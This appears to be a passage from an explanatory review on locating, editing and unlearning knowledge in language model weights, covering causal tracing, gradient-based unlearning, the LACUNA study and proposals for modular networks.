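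A good edit also has to work on paraphrases and leave related facts unchanged. If a developer changes the country that the model gives for Paris, its answer for Marseille should stay the same. Hase and colleagues scored edits on both criteria, and causal tracing was no better at predicting these scores.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another, because all the layers add to the same residual stream. The layer that stores a fact may then be only one of many places where a developer could change it. On this view, causal tracing can correctly identify where the model carries information without helping a developer choose where to edit.

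*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localization can make edits and unlearning more robust if researchers look for the mechanism that retrieves a fact instead of measuring effects on the output. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, it uses small classifiers to find the layers where the sport becomes readable from the model's activations. It compares the parts of the model found this way with the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random. If the argument is right, Hase and colleagues' result counts against causal tracing more than against localization in general.

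Later work by Wang and Veitch (2025), *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, gives another reason for caution. They studied edits that make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. An earlier method used classifiers to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed direction to their outputs. This simple edit worked far better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits were as effective as that fine-tuning. Their main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer.

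The earlier advantage came from a weak edit that happened to suit the chosen heads. Those heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some connection to what the model represents as true.

None of these experiments ranked locations by stability. But if a component's measured effect on a fact doesn't predict where to edit, a statistic that only estimates importance is unlikely to do better. Attempts to train only a model's super weights failed, which suggests that some important weights may be bad places to edit.

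### Removing knowledge instead of hiding it

Unlearning is harder to judge than editing, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Researchers test the model on a forget set of questions it should no longer answer and a retain set of questions it should answer as before. Even if the results on both are good, an attack or a little more training might still recover the knowledge.

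*To Forget or Not?* (2024) describes MemFlex, a method that chooses weights by their gradients. For each question about knowledge the model should forget, MemFlex replaces the correct answer with a random one and computes the gradient, then averages the gradients over five replacements. It selects regions where this average is large and points in a different direction from the gradient for knowledge the model should keep. A large gradient alone could pick out weights that both the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep depend on.

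*SIMU* (2025) lists several other methods that use gradients to choose weights or neurons. It notes that most of this work includes tests on models such as BERT, and that little research has explored how well the methods transfer to models that generate text.

Random selection is again a strong baseline. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly selected regions removed knowledge just as well as updating regions chosen by a localization method. The title of a 2026 study from the fourth section, *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, states that choosing by gradient was worse than choosing at random.

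In these comparisons, nobody knows where the models stored the knowledge, so checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the location in advance. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal details such as phone numbers and driver's licences. Ordinary text could update every weight, but the personal details were divided among six groups of people, and each group's details could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

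Three groups formed the forget set and three formed the retain set. The weights that unlearning should change therefore made up 15% of those eligible, so random selection would be right about 15% of the time. Boglioni and colleagues found that leading unlearning methods suppressed the answers well but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and that attacks could recover the information.

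They then gave a simple gradient method the true locations, and it erased the information thoroughly and resisted the same attacks. This could explain why random regions do so well in other tests. A method can stop a model from giving an answer by changing any of many sets of weights, but destroying the information may require changing the weights that hold it.

The researchers obtained this result with knowledge they had confined to known weights. A fact learned in ordinary pretraining may not be confined this way, and then there would be no exact set of weights to give the method.

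Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether masked training had left a detectable trace in the weights' final values. A classifier trained to find one scored 0.485, barely above the 0.438 expected from guessing. How far the weights moved during training might be more informative, though probably in the opposite direction from the stability hypothesis. The chosen weights received updates from both the personal details and the ordinary text, so they should have moved further than the rest. A search for stable weights would then tend to miss the ones that hold the private information.

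### When every weight has several jobs

Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, argue that better scores can't solve the underlying problem, which they call weight entanglement. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct outputs, whichever weights produce them. Recognizing an object and predicting its motion may depend on overlapping sets of weights, so changing one ability disturbs the other. They compare this to a motor in which every part contributes to every function, so a mechanic can't replace a worn part without retuning the whole machine.

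Changing one output while preserving the others may require editing several weights together, and sometimes it is impossible. Suppose two weights, a and b, produce two outputs, a + b and a − b. Changing either weight alone changes both outputs, so no ranking of single weights can identify an edit that changes only the first. Raising both weights by 0.5 adds 1 to the first output and leaves the second unchanged. But if the network also has a third output equal to a, keeping the second and third outputs fixed means that neither weight can change, so the first output can't change either.

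A selective edit is therefore sometimes possible even when abilities share weights. ROME's coordinated changes to a whole matrix can succeed where changes to single weights would fail. But as more abilities share the same weights, fewer safe combinations of changes remain. Chindemi and Grewe don't measure how often large language models have none left.

Some forgotten abilities may still be present in the weights. Translating a prompt into another language can recover part of an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. In such cases, the model seems to have stopped using the relevant weights, and penalties on changing them might not have helped.

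Their proposal is to build networks from parts that a developer can select and change separately. In a Vector Network, which Pokel and Grewe developed, each layer has a collection of simple matrices called operator atoms. For each input x, the network searches for a small combination of them:

W(x) = g₁A₁ + g₂A₂ + … + g_K A_K

The A's are the atoms, and most of the g's are close to zero. The search looks for g's that reconstruct the layer's input from few atoms and, where the next layer supplies a target, also match it. Training then updates each atom in proportion to its g, so an atom whose g is near zero hardly changes.

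If an atom in such a network stays stable, the network probably hasn't needed it for recent inputs. The atom could still be essential for other inputs, like the embedding of a rare word in an ordinary language model. A developer would learn more about the atom's role from the record of when the network selected it than from its stability.

On controlled tests that combine familiar elements in new ways, Vector Networks often made much smaller errors than ordinary networks, including transformers, by up to a factor of ten. Chindemi and Grewe acknowledge that these results don't show that each atom has one function or keeps it as training continues. They say showing this will require targeted ablations, continued training on new tasks, and problems that the test designers haven't divided into neat parts.

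LACUNA shows that an ordinary transformer can also store some information in weights that a developer can later find and change. It does this by controlling which weights each piece of text can update. But developers have to decide before training what they might want to remove.
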